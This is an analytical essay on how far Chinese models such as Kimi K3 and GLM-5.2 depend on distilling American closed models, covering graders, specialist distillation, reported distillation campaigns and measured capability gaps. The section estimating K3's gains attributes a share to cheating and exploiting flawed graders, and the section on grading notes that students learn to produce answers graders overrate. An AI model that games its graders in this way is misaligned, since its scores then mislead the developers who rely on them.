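### Closed models as graders

The follower's model writes, say, 16 reports on the same question. The developer sends each one to a closed model, along with the question and a list of what a good report should contain, and asks for a score out of ten. GRPO then uses these scores in place of passes and failures. The developer needs only the scores, so hiding the closed model's reasoning and token probabilities would not prevent this.

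The student still learns from its own attempts, but another company's model grades them. Training keeps producing new attempts, so the developer has to keep querying that model. A follower could therefore be well past the cold start and still depend on a closed model. It could reduce this dependence by saving a large set of scored attempts and training its own grader to predict the scores, though that grader might become unreliable as the student began to produce work unlike anything in the set.

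CNAS thinks a capable grader matters most for tasks such as converting a large program to another language while preserving every feature. It adds that a developer using American models as graders runs part of its training on American hardware, which frees its own chips for other work.

Just after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Thompson argued more broadly that distillation has given Chinese developers a bigger advantage as reinforcement learning has become more important. They don't have to build environments from scratch, because they can "simply use frontier labs models as teachers." Thompson considers this a big reason why Chinese models cost less to develop, though not the only one.

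Thompson doesn't specify what these teachers do, which affects the argument. A closed model can supply worked solutions, write new tasks and tests, or grade attempts. It can't fully replace an environment, because the student needs the results of its own actions and a saved solution records only the results of the teacher's. Thompson's most specific example is Thinking Machines, an American company that used Chinese models to get its reinforcement learning past the cold start. Toulme's account already allows for that use.

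Lambert took Thompson to mean grading, and replied that followers can't afford to use Fable that way. Thompson's prices for Sol, a leading OpenAI model, allow a rough estimate of the cost of grading. Sol costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. If it read 6,000 tokens per attempt and wrote 1,000 in reply, grading the roughly 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would cost about $320,000. The training itself took 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. With attempts of 600,000 tokens, grading would cost about $16 million, and training perhaps $20 million if its cost grew in proportion to the length of the attempts.

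So using a leading closed model to grade everything would roughly double the bill or more. That supports Lambert's objection, but a follower can still use the closed model only on tasks where cheaper graders fail. Paying a rival for grading could also be worthwhile for a follower that has money but can't buy more advanced chips.

Lambert's second objection is that the known volumes of such use are too small to have had much effect. According to CNAS, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is three times the number of attempts in R1-Zero's training, so it is enough for serious grading. But the total covers everything the three companies used Claude for, and nobody outside knows how much of it was grading.

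Lambert also says that a stronger grader would not add much because grading by models is messy. GRPO learns by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task. If two reports deserve a six and a seven but the grader's scores vary randomly by two points, training will often reinforce the worse one. A grader may also consistently give higher scores to certain kinds of answers, such as long ones, and the student will learn to produce them. A better model should make fewer of both errors, but nobody has published a comparison showing how much a follower's model improves when Claude or GPT grades it.

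Lambert and Thompson draw opposite conclusions from the growth of reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation matters less as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning and less from supervised fine-tuning on copied answers. That follows only if closed models play little part in the reinforcement learning. Lambert is probably right about mathematics and much of programming, where software can check the work. Thompson's view is more plausible for long, open-ended jobs, but no direct evidence supports it.

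### Distillation from a developer's own specialists

Followers use strong teachers late in training, but many of these are models they have trained themselves. A developer makes several copies of a model that has been through SFT and trains each with reinforcement learning in a different field, such as mathematics, coding or web search. It then combines their skills in a single student model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a task and the specialist for that field scores every token the student wrote.

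*SAIL* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, writes the quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t m_t\, D\big(\pi_{k(x)}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The task is $x$, the student's attempt is $\tau$, and $s_t$ is everything the student has seen and written before token $t$. The student's probabilities for the next token are $\pi_\theta$, and those of the specialist for that task are $\pi_{k(x)}$. $D$ measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the student wrote and 0 for anything else, such as the output of a test, which the student shouldn't learn to imitate.

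This gives the student far more information than a single pass-or-fail reward, because an attempt of 6,000 tokens gets 6,000 corrections. Suppose the student drops a term from an equation, a step to which it gave a probability of 70 percent and the specialist would have given 5 percent. Training makes that step less likely, even if all 16 attempts at the problem failed and the student would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. The student can therefore skip the cold start, but only because the specialist has already been through it.

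Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the combined model matches or beats its strongest specialist in most fields. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models trained this way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that learned from twelve specialists. Only one specialist scores each attempt, so scoring takes no more compute with twelve specialists than with one. The developer still has to train all twelve and fit them on its chips.

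The on-policy part may not be essential. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on saved answers from the specialists worked as well. In that study, simply combining the specialists' weights recovered most of the gain. In the paper's own experiments with models that handle images and text, combining weights closed 67 percent of the gap between the starting model and its specialists before any distillation.

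All these methods depend on specialists that the developer trained through its own reinforcement learning, with its own tasks and compute, so none of them is a way of copying a rival. A follower would also struggle to use Claude or GPT as the teacher, because a customer of a closed model gets only text. However, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the specialists start from a shared SFT model. Earlier copying could still have played a part, because that model may have learned from a closed model's answers. Lambert says these extra stages make it harder to work out how much such answers contribute to the finished model.

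### What the base model limits

A follower with enough compute, tasks and graders still has to start from a base model. Researchers judge base models by their loss (lower is better), which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan says researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a better base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length, so in this case reinforcement learning on an older base model raised the score more than a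 better base model did.

A follower can't count on this advantage, because leaders now combine better base models with extensive reinforcement learning. A better base model also reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs. When Khatri and colleagues trained a much larger model with the same method, it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and was on course to level off at a higher performance. This comparison excludes the compute used to pre-train the larger model. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size depends predictably on the compute available, so a developer can't choose the two separately.

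OpenAI's base models have recently been improving much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the company's figures for the evaluation group METR. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A follower that keeps applying reinforcement learning to the same base model is therefore competing with leaders whose base models are improving.

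One way to respond is to build a larger model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* suggests that K3's practical ability may be about what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size. According to the post, Claude's outputs probably contributed to K3 but fall far short of explaining it, and Moonshot is likely to need a while before it can increase the size of its models this much again.

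## What the record of particular developers shows

Moonshot built Kimi K3 on a larger base model and gave it a great deal of reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic and the White House, it also trained K3 on Claude's outputs. Other Chinese developers have used the same methods in different proportions. Their records show fairly clearly that they distilled closed American models, but it is much harder to tell how much their own models depended on distillation.

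### The volumes Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

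Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted help with coding and with agents that use software tools. DeepSeek's requests were more varied. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and others asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents or party leaders. DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that could have led to them. This provides reasoning text even when the original traces are hidden, but the reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

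Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic told two senators by letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 a day, enough to pass DeepSeek's reported total in under six hours.

Outsiders can't check these figures, because only Anthropic has the records. It says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, treats the counts as unverified minimums covering different periods. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports American limits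 on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. According to the official, they also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

### From exchanges to training data

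To judge whether these volumes could matter, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges for Moonshot and MiniMax together contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table below applies the same assumption to each company and compares the result with the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's SFT dataset.

| Developer | Reported exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's SFT data |
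|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 14–36 |

Lambert thinks the total for Moonshot and MiniMax is large enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and that a dataset ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be quite reasonable.

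But the estimates for coding agents may be far too high. An agent calls the model again after each command it runs, and each call usually includes the whole job so far. Anthropic doesn't define "exchange". If it counts every call, and a typical job takes 50 calls, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would contain only 576,000 complete jobs. Adding up the tokens would then count the early part of each job up to 50 times. Even so, 576,000 jobs would be a large collection, since Lambert puts typical SFT datasets at around a million prompts.

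Not every token a developer buys ends up in its training data. A developer might have Claude read a long document and return only a cleaned paragraph, or might keep only one of ten solutions Claude writes. Some of the traffic may also have come from engineers using Claude for their ordinary work. But Anthropic's count could also understate how much data these companies collected, because it covers only the accounts Anthropic caught and leaves out anything collected from OpenAI or Google.

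### More than a start requires

Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next flagship model, and guesses that they came from a small team that much of the company knew nothing about. Had each exchange graded one answer for reinforcement learning, they would have covered only about 290 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps.

The copied answers could have been more useful if they were worked solutions. Guha and colleagues used 31,600 questions at a time to teach a small model to reason, and in Qu's experiments a hundred examples were enough to get reinforcement learning started. If copying only gets a model started, as Toulme says, a developer should need few copied answers. A small number of them is therefore weak evidence that copying didn't matter.

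The large volumes are harder to fit into Toulme's account. If a developer wanted to get its model started on 1,000 kinds of task, with 100 solutions for each and 50 calls per solution, it would need five million exchanges. MiniMax's reported total is more than twice that, and Alibaba's is nearly six times. The assumptions are rough, and hard tasks may need many failed requests before Claude produces a usable solution. But the totals suggest that these companies wanted more from Claude than a first few successes. They may have used it for bulk training data or for writing new tasks, which Anthropic lists among the likely purposes.

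The reported volumes don't show that the heaviest users of Claude's outputs have the best models, as one might also expect if those outputs were the main source of Chinese progress. Moonshot had about an eighth of Alibaba's volume, but in *On Kimi K3* Mowshowitz expected the model Moonshot had released to be the most capable open-weight model once its weights came out, though Alibaba's next Qwen model might beat it. The comparison covers only four companies and uses counts from different months, so it can't support much of a conclusion.

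### MiniMax changes teachers

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

MiniMax was experienced in reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues had adopted its method of updating a model's weights for their own experiments at Meta. But MiniMax was still collecting Claude's outputs in coding and tool use, and it wanted the newest version immediately. So a developer can be good at reinforcement learning and still find a stronger teacher model useful.

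The speed of the change is weaker evidence of how much MiniMax gained. Switching models usually means changing a name in the request, which takes almost no effort. A day is also far too short to train a student on the new outputs and compare it with one trained on the old. MiniMax must have expected a better model to be a better teacher, an assumption that the experiments on reasoning traces show is often wrong. About half its traffic stayed on the older model, perhaps because that model was good enough for those tasks.

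### GLM-5.2 and its successor

Toulme built his argument on GLM-5.2, but little is publicly known about what its developer, Zhipu, took from Claude. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Zhipu of illicit distillation too, but the February and June disclosures give volumes only for the other four companies.

Zhipu could hardly have trained GLM-5.2 on Fable 5, which first appeared only days before Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers on June 13. Older Claude models had been available for long enough. Toulme's view that GLM-5.2 had advanced beyond its teacher model and Mowshowitz's view that it was distilled from Claude could therefore both still be right.

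GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 on the same base model fit Toulme's prediction of improvement through practice, but distillation could also explain them. Fable had been open to the public since July 1 and GLM-5.3 came out in August, so Zhipu would have had several weeks to collect Fable's outputs. Nothing public shows that it did, but unless someone can rule this out, the gains can't count as progress made without a teacher model.

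### Kimi K3 and the newest Claude

The White House's most specific accusation was against Moonshot. On July 22, six days after Moonshot released K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the company had distilled Fable to make it. According to CyberScoop, he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that Kratsios defended legitimate distillation the same week, so his complaint was about how Moonshot obtained Fable's outputs.

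Researchers responded that the government had given no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, said that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

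Xian's count leaves out Fable's first appearance, which came 37 days before K3's release. But Anthropic disabled Fable worldwide after the US government restricted it on June 12, so customers could use it for only about half of that time.

Neither period is long enough for Moonshot to have pre-trained K3 after seeing Fable, but collecting data takes much less time. At the daily rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, one week would yield about 4.5 million exchanges, more than Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot by February. Training on them would have been harder to fit in. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes SFT, then reinforcement learning for nine specialist models, then distillation from those specialists into a single student. Fable's answers would normally have entered at the SFT stage, so Moonshot would have had to complete all the later training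 in a few weeks at most.

According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot had K3 practice as an agent during that later training in 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can act without affecting anything else. If each sandbox held one attempt, K3 made 15 attempts for every exchange with Claude that Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot by February.

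Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, while Mowshowitz thinks K3's distillation from Claude probably came largely from Fable. The order of the training stages supports Lambert's view. Moonshot could still have used Fable to grade some late attempts, or added a last round of training on Fable's answers, but earlier Claude models are much more plausible as K3's main outside teachers.

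The timing objection is therefore a better answer to the charge about Fable than to the charge about Claude. K3's behaviour is good evidence that its training data included text from Claude. One user found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten. Others noticed that its reasoning, like Claude's, often ends with decisions about formatting. The researcher Jan Betley reported that K3, like Claude, tends to rate an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic, which Moonshot had no reason to teach it. K3 could have picked up some of these habits from Claude conversations posted on the web, but these habits and Anthropic's account records together make direct distillation the more likely explanation.

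Such habits can't show where K3's ability came from, just as R1's student didn't owe its scores to writing "Wait".

K3's weaknesses are also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was far behind the leading models in mathematics and, according to an independent British test, in cybersecurity. It says both gaps could be signs of distillation. Learning from Fable could explain the cybersecurity gap, because Fable refuses many requests in that field and a student trained on its answers would see few examples. But K3's main teacher probably wasn't Fable, and Moonshot may have done little training in cybersecurity. Refusals wouldn't explain the mathematics gap, since closed models answer mathematics questions freely. A model that had practised mostly on coding tasks could show the same weaknesses without any teacher.

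Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter its rival Moonshot, tried K3 on coding jobs and thought distillation couldn't explain away its performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Arena's coding leaderboard ranked K3 first, ahead of Fable 5. That is hard to achieve by imitation alone, though the ranking doesn't cover every kind of work.

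### Putting a number on Claude's share

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, offered the only numerical breakdown of K3's gains, which Mowshowitz quotes in full:

| Source of the gain | Leech's estimate |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, with shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flawed graders | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
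| Underlying gains that extend to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| Innovations that Western leaders had not already matched | 10% |

The percentages divide up only K3's "outsized benchmark gains", meaning its unusually large improvement on tests. Most of what K3 can do, including whatever it learned in ordinary pre-training, is outside the calculation, so Leech is not claiming that K3 would keep 85 percent of its skill without Claude.

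Leech splits the 15 percent for distillation into 3 points for imitating Claude's outputs, 5 for data that Moonshot generated itself and had frontier models grade, and 7 for rejection sampling, in which K3 makes many attempts and Moonshot keeps those that a frontier model approves. By this estimate, Claude's judgements contributed four times as much as its text. This is closer to Thompson's picture of distillation than to Lambert's, and would mean that a follower needs access to frontier models for as long as it trains.

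Leech called the figures a guess. In *America First*, mtslive repeats them without knowing how confident Leech would be in them, and suggests that someone should measure how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. Until someone does, Leech's estimate is useful mainly as a list of explanations to check a high score against. He attributes roughly two-thirds of his total to cheating or to training for tests and common uses, so he would expect much of K3's apparent gain to disappear on unfamiliar work.

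### A large developer that refused to distill

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the best available example of a Chinese developer working without outside teacher models. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarizes a Chinese report by the journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous people familiar with the company's discussions. In 2023, some ByteDance engineers used data from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. That April the company began checking how its staff used GPT, and its model team then banned GPT-generated text from training data. The company later sampled its own models' outputs and compared them with GPT's, partly to check whether the people it paid to write training examples were secretly using GPT.

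Researchers at Seed, ByteDance's AI lab, have reopened the question at least three times since 2025. The first debate followed the release of DeepSeek's R1. Some researchers believed Seed had talent and computing power comparable to DeepSeek's but had failed to build a model that reasoned as well. They proposed adding answers from closed American models to Seed's training process, and ByteDance rejected the proposal.

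The second came around the start of 2026, when American developers were installing large numbers of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies couldn't buy. Supporters of distillation argued that better data could make up for weaker chips. They said Seed could learn from a frontier model's outputs which approaches worked, and avoid using scarce computing power on the others. Support for the idea grew inside the lab, but ByteDance's top management again didn't approve it.

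Moonshot's K3 set off the third and most heated debate. Moonshot had less money and fewer chips than ByteDance, yet K3 was competing with the leading American models. Researchers now suggested a compromise in which Seed would learn only from open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without fake accounts or disputes over access. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected this too. He told the lab several times that it could accept being temporarily behind but should not distill. Seed may still distill from ByteDance's own models.

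The results so far are not encouraging for Toulme's view. ByteDance's best models have fallen behind those of smaller Chinese developers, according to Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026), which also says that Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distilling Claude. If reinforcement learning could easily replace a teacher, one would expect ByteDance to be ahead of Moonshot, which has less money and computing power. Zhang also accepts that the ban puts ByteDance at a disadvantage, at least for a while.

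Seed's researchers can judge better than any outsider what they were missing, and many of them wanted to distill. But they were also explaining why their own models had fallen behind, and pointing to a rival's use of Claude is more comfortable than crediting the rival with better research.

A comparison with one company is weak for other reasons too. Moonshot and ByteDance differ in their staff, priorities and research methods, and any of these could explain the difference between their models. ByteDance became a leader in video generation, for instance, so it may have put more of its best people there. Pekingnology also notes that ByteDance's language models rarely appear on international leaderboards, which makes their quality hard to judge.

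ByteDance's rule is also much stricter than the loss of access Toulme discussed. A follower that could no longer query Claude could still learn from K3 or GLM-5.2, but Zhang forbids that too. If ByteDance has lost ground because of its ban, some of the loss comes from giving up open-weight teachers. It is also not certain that everyone obeyed the rule. After the third debate, the company introduced a more explicit policy and new technical checks to trace suspected distillation, which suggests it was not confident that the rule had worked.

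Microsoft is a second company that had a large budget and trained without an outside teacher. Its MAI-Thinking-1 also performed worse than the models that GLM-5.2 nearly matched that month. But it was Microsoft's first reasoning model built this way, so the gap could come from inexperience as well as from the lack of a teacher. Both cases are consistent with distillation giving a considerable advantage, but they don't show how long that advantage would last once a company had built up its own tasks, graders and specialist models.

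### The main reason or one factor

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Most of the examples in the Reuters investigation show how common distillation has become, rather than how much it contributes to the best Chinese models. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used GPT-4o mini to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to help produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

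In a paper from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. By then GPT-4o was almost two years old, and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, had beaten it easily on mathematics and science a year earlier. The researchers probably chose GPT-4o because it was convenient, since a team that needed frontier ability would hardly have picked it. An open-weight model might have done as well.

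A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that Chinese teams distill American models because the American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and the team can then use that answer repeatedly in training. This saves computing power however capable the team's own model is, so it would make sense even for a company whose model could have answered the question after enough attempts.

The official and the two insiders may also mean different things by a cause. Distilled answers and reinforcement learning each make the other more useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a base model scores 20. SFT on a teacher's answers alone raises the score to 35, reinforcement learning alone raises it only to 30 because the model rarely succeeds at first, and the two together raise it to 70. If distillation is credited with the gain it produces alone, it contributed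 15 of the 50 points gained, or 30 percent. If it is credited with what the finished model would lose without it, it contributed 40 points, or 80 percent. With these invented numbers, the insiders could reasonably call distillation one factor and the official could reasonably call it the main one, even though they are describing the same model.

A fixed percentage such as Leech's does not show this. The 80 percent also does not show that the developer depends on the teacher. If the developer could reach 65 by buying worked solutions from experts, losing the teacher would lower its score by only 5 points.

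### What would show dependence

No outsider can train K3 twice, once with Claude's outputs and once without. Moonshot could run a smaller version of that experiment, but it has little reason to publish a result showing a large benefit, and few people in Washington would believe a result showing a small one. Even SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that benchmark scores alone can't separate Chinese engineering gains from what developers learned through copying.

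These companies' efforts to get Claude's outputs are weak evidence that they depend on those outputs, because the outputs are cheap. At the price Thompson gives for OpenAI's Sol, the tokens in the estimate for Alibaba would cost roughly $9 million to $22 million if Claude had written all of them. A company training frontier models might spend that much for a modest improvement. Mowshowitz likewise thinks Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little.

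A sudden loss of access would be more informative. If Anthropic cut off a developer halfway through a campaign, and the resulting model was weak in just the skills the developer had been collecting, that would be good evidence of dependence. Anthropic came close to observing this with MiniMax, whose campaign it watched from data generation to the model's launch. But its statement describes the traffic, not how the data affected the model. The weeks in June when Fable was unavailable don't help much, since developers could still use older Claude models.

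Lambert's team generated much of the training data for Olmo 3 on an American government supercomputer and with donated cloud credits, using millions of GPU-hours. That work didn't require breaking any company's rules, and a Chinese developer could do something similar with open-weight models, but it would have to use chips that it needs for reinforcement learning. Lambert suggests that closed models appeal to companies with more money than chips mainly because getting into a banned service is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of GPUs and setting them up.

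## How the gap has moved, and what each view predicts

Outsiders can't retrain K3 without Claude's outputs, but they can measure how far followers trail the leaders and see whether the distance grows when a leader restricts access. A simple model with invented numbers shows what to look for. A leader gains $g$ points a year on some scale of ability, and a follower gains $h$ points a year by its own work. The follower also copies. Copying helps more when the leader is further ahead, because the leader's models can then do more that the follower's can't. Suppose it adds $d$ points a year for each point of the gap $G$. The gap then grows at this rate:

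$$\frac{\mathrm{d}G}{\mathrm{d}t} = g - h - d\,G$$

It stops growing at $(g-h)/d$ points, where copying exactly makes up for the follower's slower progress.

If $g$ is 18, $h$ is 12 and $d$ is 1, the gap settles at 6 points, or 4 months of the leader's progress. If copying then stops, the gap grows by 6 points a year, so after a year the follower is 12 points, or 8 months, behind. The follower can still run reinforcement learning without a teacher and improve by 12 points a year, but it would need an $h$ of at least 18 to be independent in the strong sense. Toulme's argument supports only an $h$ well above zero.

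A steady gap doesn't reveal how much a follower depends on copying. All four followers in this table stay 6 points behind for as long as they can copy:

| Follower | Own gain per year ($h$) | Copying rate ($d$) | Gap a year after copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 | 0 | 6 points, 4 months |
| Slightly dependent | 15 | 0.5 | 9 points, 6 months |
| Dependent | 12 | 1 | 12 points, 8 months |
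| Heavily dependent | 6 | 2 | 18 points, 12 months |

A real cut-off would probably do less damage than the table suggests, because a follower that lost Claude's answers could still read published methods and query open-weight models. If losing access only halved $d$ from 1 to 0.5, the dependent follower would be about 8.4 points, or less than 6 months, behind after a year.

### The newest measurements

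Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. Raschka used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that keeps models from different years on one scale, and counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leader in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

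The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December, although export controls don't limit Amazon's supply of chips.

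K3.1 Pro looks much weaker on another index from the same company. In late October, Artificial Analysis revised its main index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more tests with private questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the revised version and ranked 12th, while Fable 5.2 scored 65. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published the day the model came out, reports that it scored 55 on the old version, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

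Part of this change comes from the leaders' progress, since Fable 5.2 appeared only in November. A new leading model immediately widens the gap in points. It doesn't affect Raschka's three-month figure, which depends on when the leaders passed K3.1 Pro's score, not on how far they have advanced since.

The rest probably comes from the tests. 祁 thinks the new ones expose weaknesses that older benchmarks missed. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that combines 17 benchmarks, supports this view. It puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. A developer can train for a public test, either deliberately or by accident because its questions have spread across the web, so private tests are a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

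In cybersecurity, the gap is usually longer than Raschka's estimate. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July, after measuring 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had broadly held, even though the leaders had made unusually large advances in the spring.

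Epoch AI's broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months using the same comparison. It also found that Chinese models, whether open or closed, trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

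These averages cover different models and different periods, so they are weak evidence that the gap fell from seven months to four. The best open-weight model in 2024 was sometimes Meta's, and Chinese developers were much weaker in 2023 than they are now. AISI's figures are better evidence that the gap narrowed, because one team applied similar tests throughout.

### One model, five different gaps

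The measured gap for GLM-5.2, the model behind Toulme's argument, depends heavily on the choice of test. Several groups, including AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared it with older closed models soon after Zhipu released its weights in June 2026. AISI's results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI's are in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The figure for the Artificial Analysis index comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models.

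| Test | GLM-5.2 performed like | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| British short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| American cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| American tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| British simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The simulated attacks are much longer than the other British tasks, so small differences in reliability matter more. One involves 32 steps across a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the results on the short tasks because it used far fewer simulated networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

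These results also suggest that followers are not always furthest behind in cybersecurity. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in that field than overall.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Nearly all these figures are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leaders had the follower's present ability. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. In the simple model, the backward-looking gap is $G/g$ years, and the forward-looking gap is $G$ divided by the follower's rate of improvement. The two are equal while the gap is steady, because both companies are then improving at the same rate. If copying stops, the dependent follower is at first still 4 months behind by the backward-looking measure, but it now needs 6 months to gain the missing 6 points.

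*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis written days after Moonshot announced K3 in July, estimated both kinds of gap. It relied mainly on the ECI, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve like this one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known results at once, so a good score on a hard test raises a model's estimated ability more than the same score on an easy one. The Artificial Analysis index instead used fixed weights and gave 58 percent of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems.

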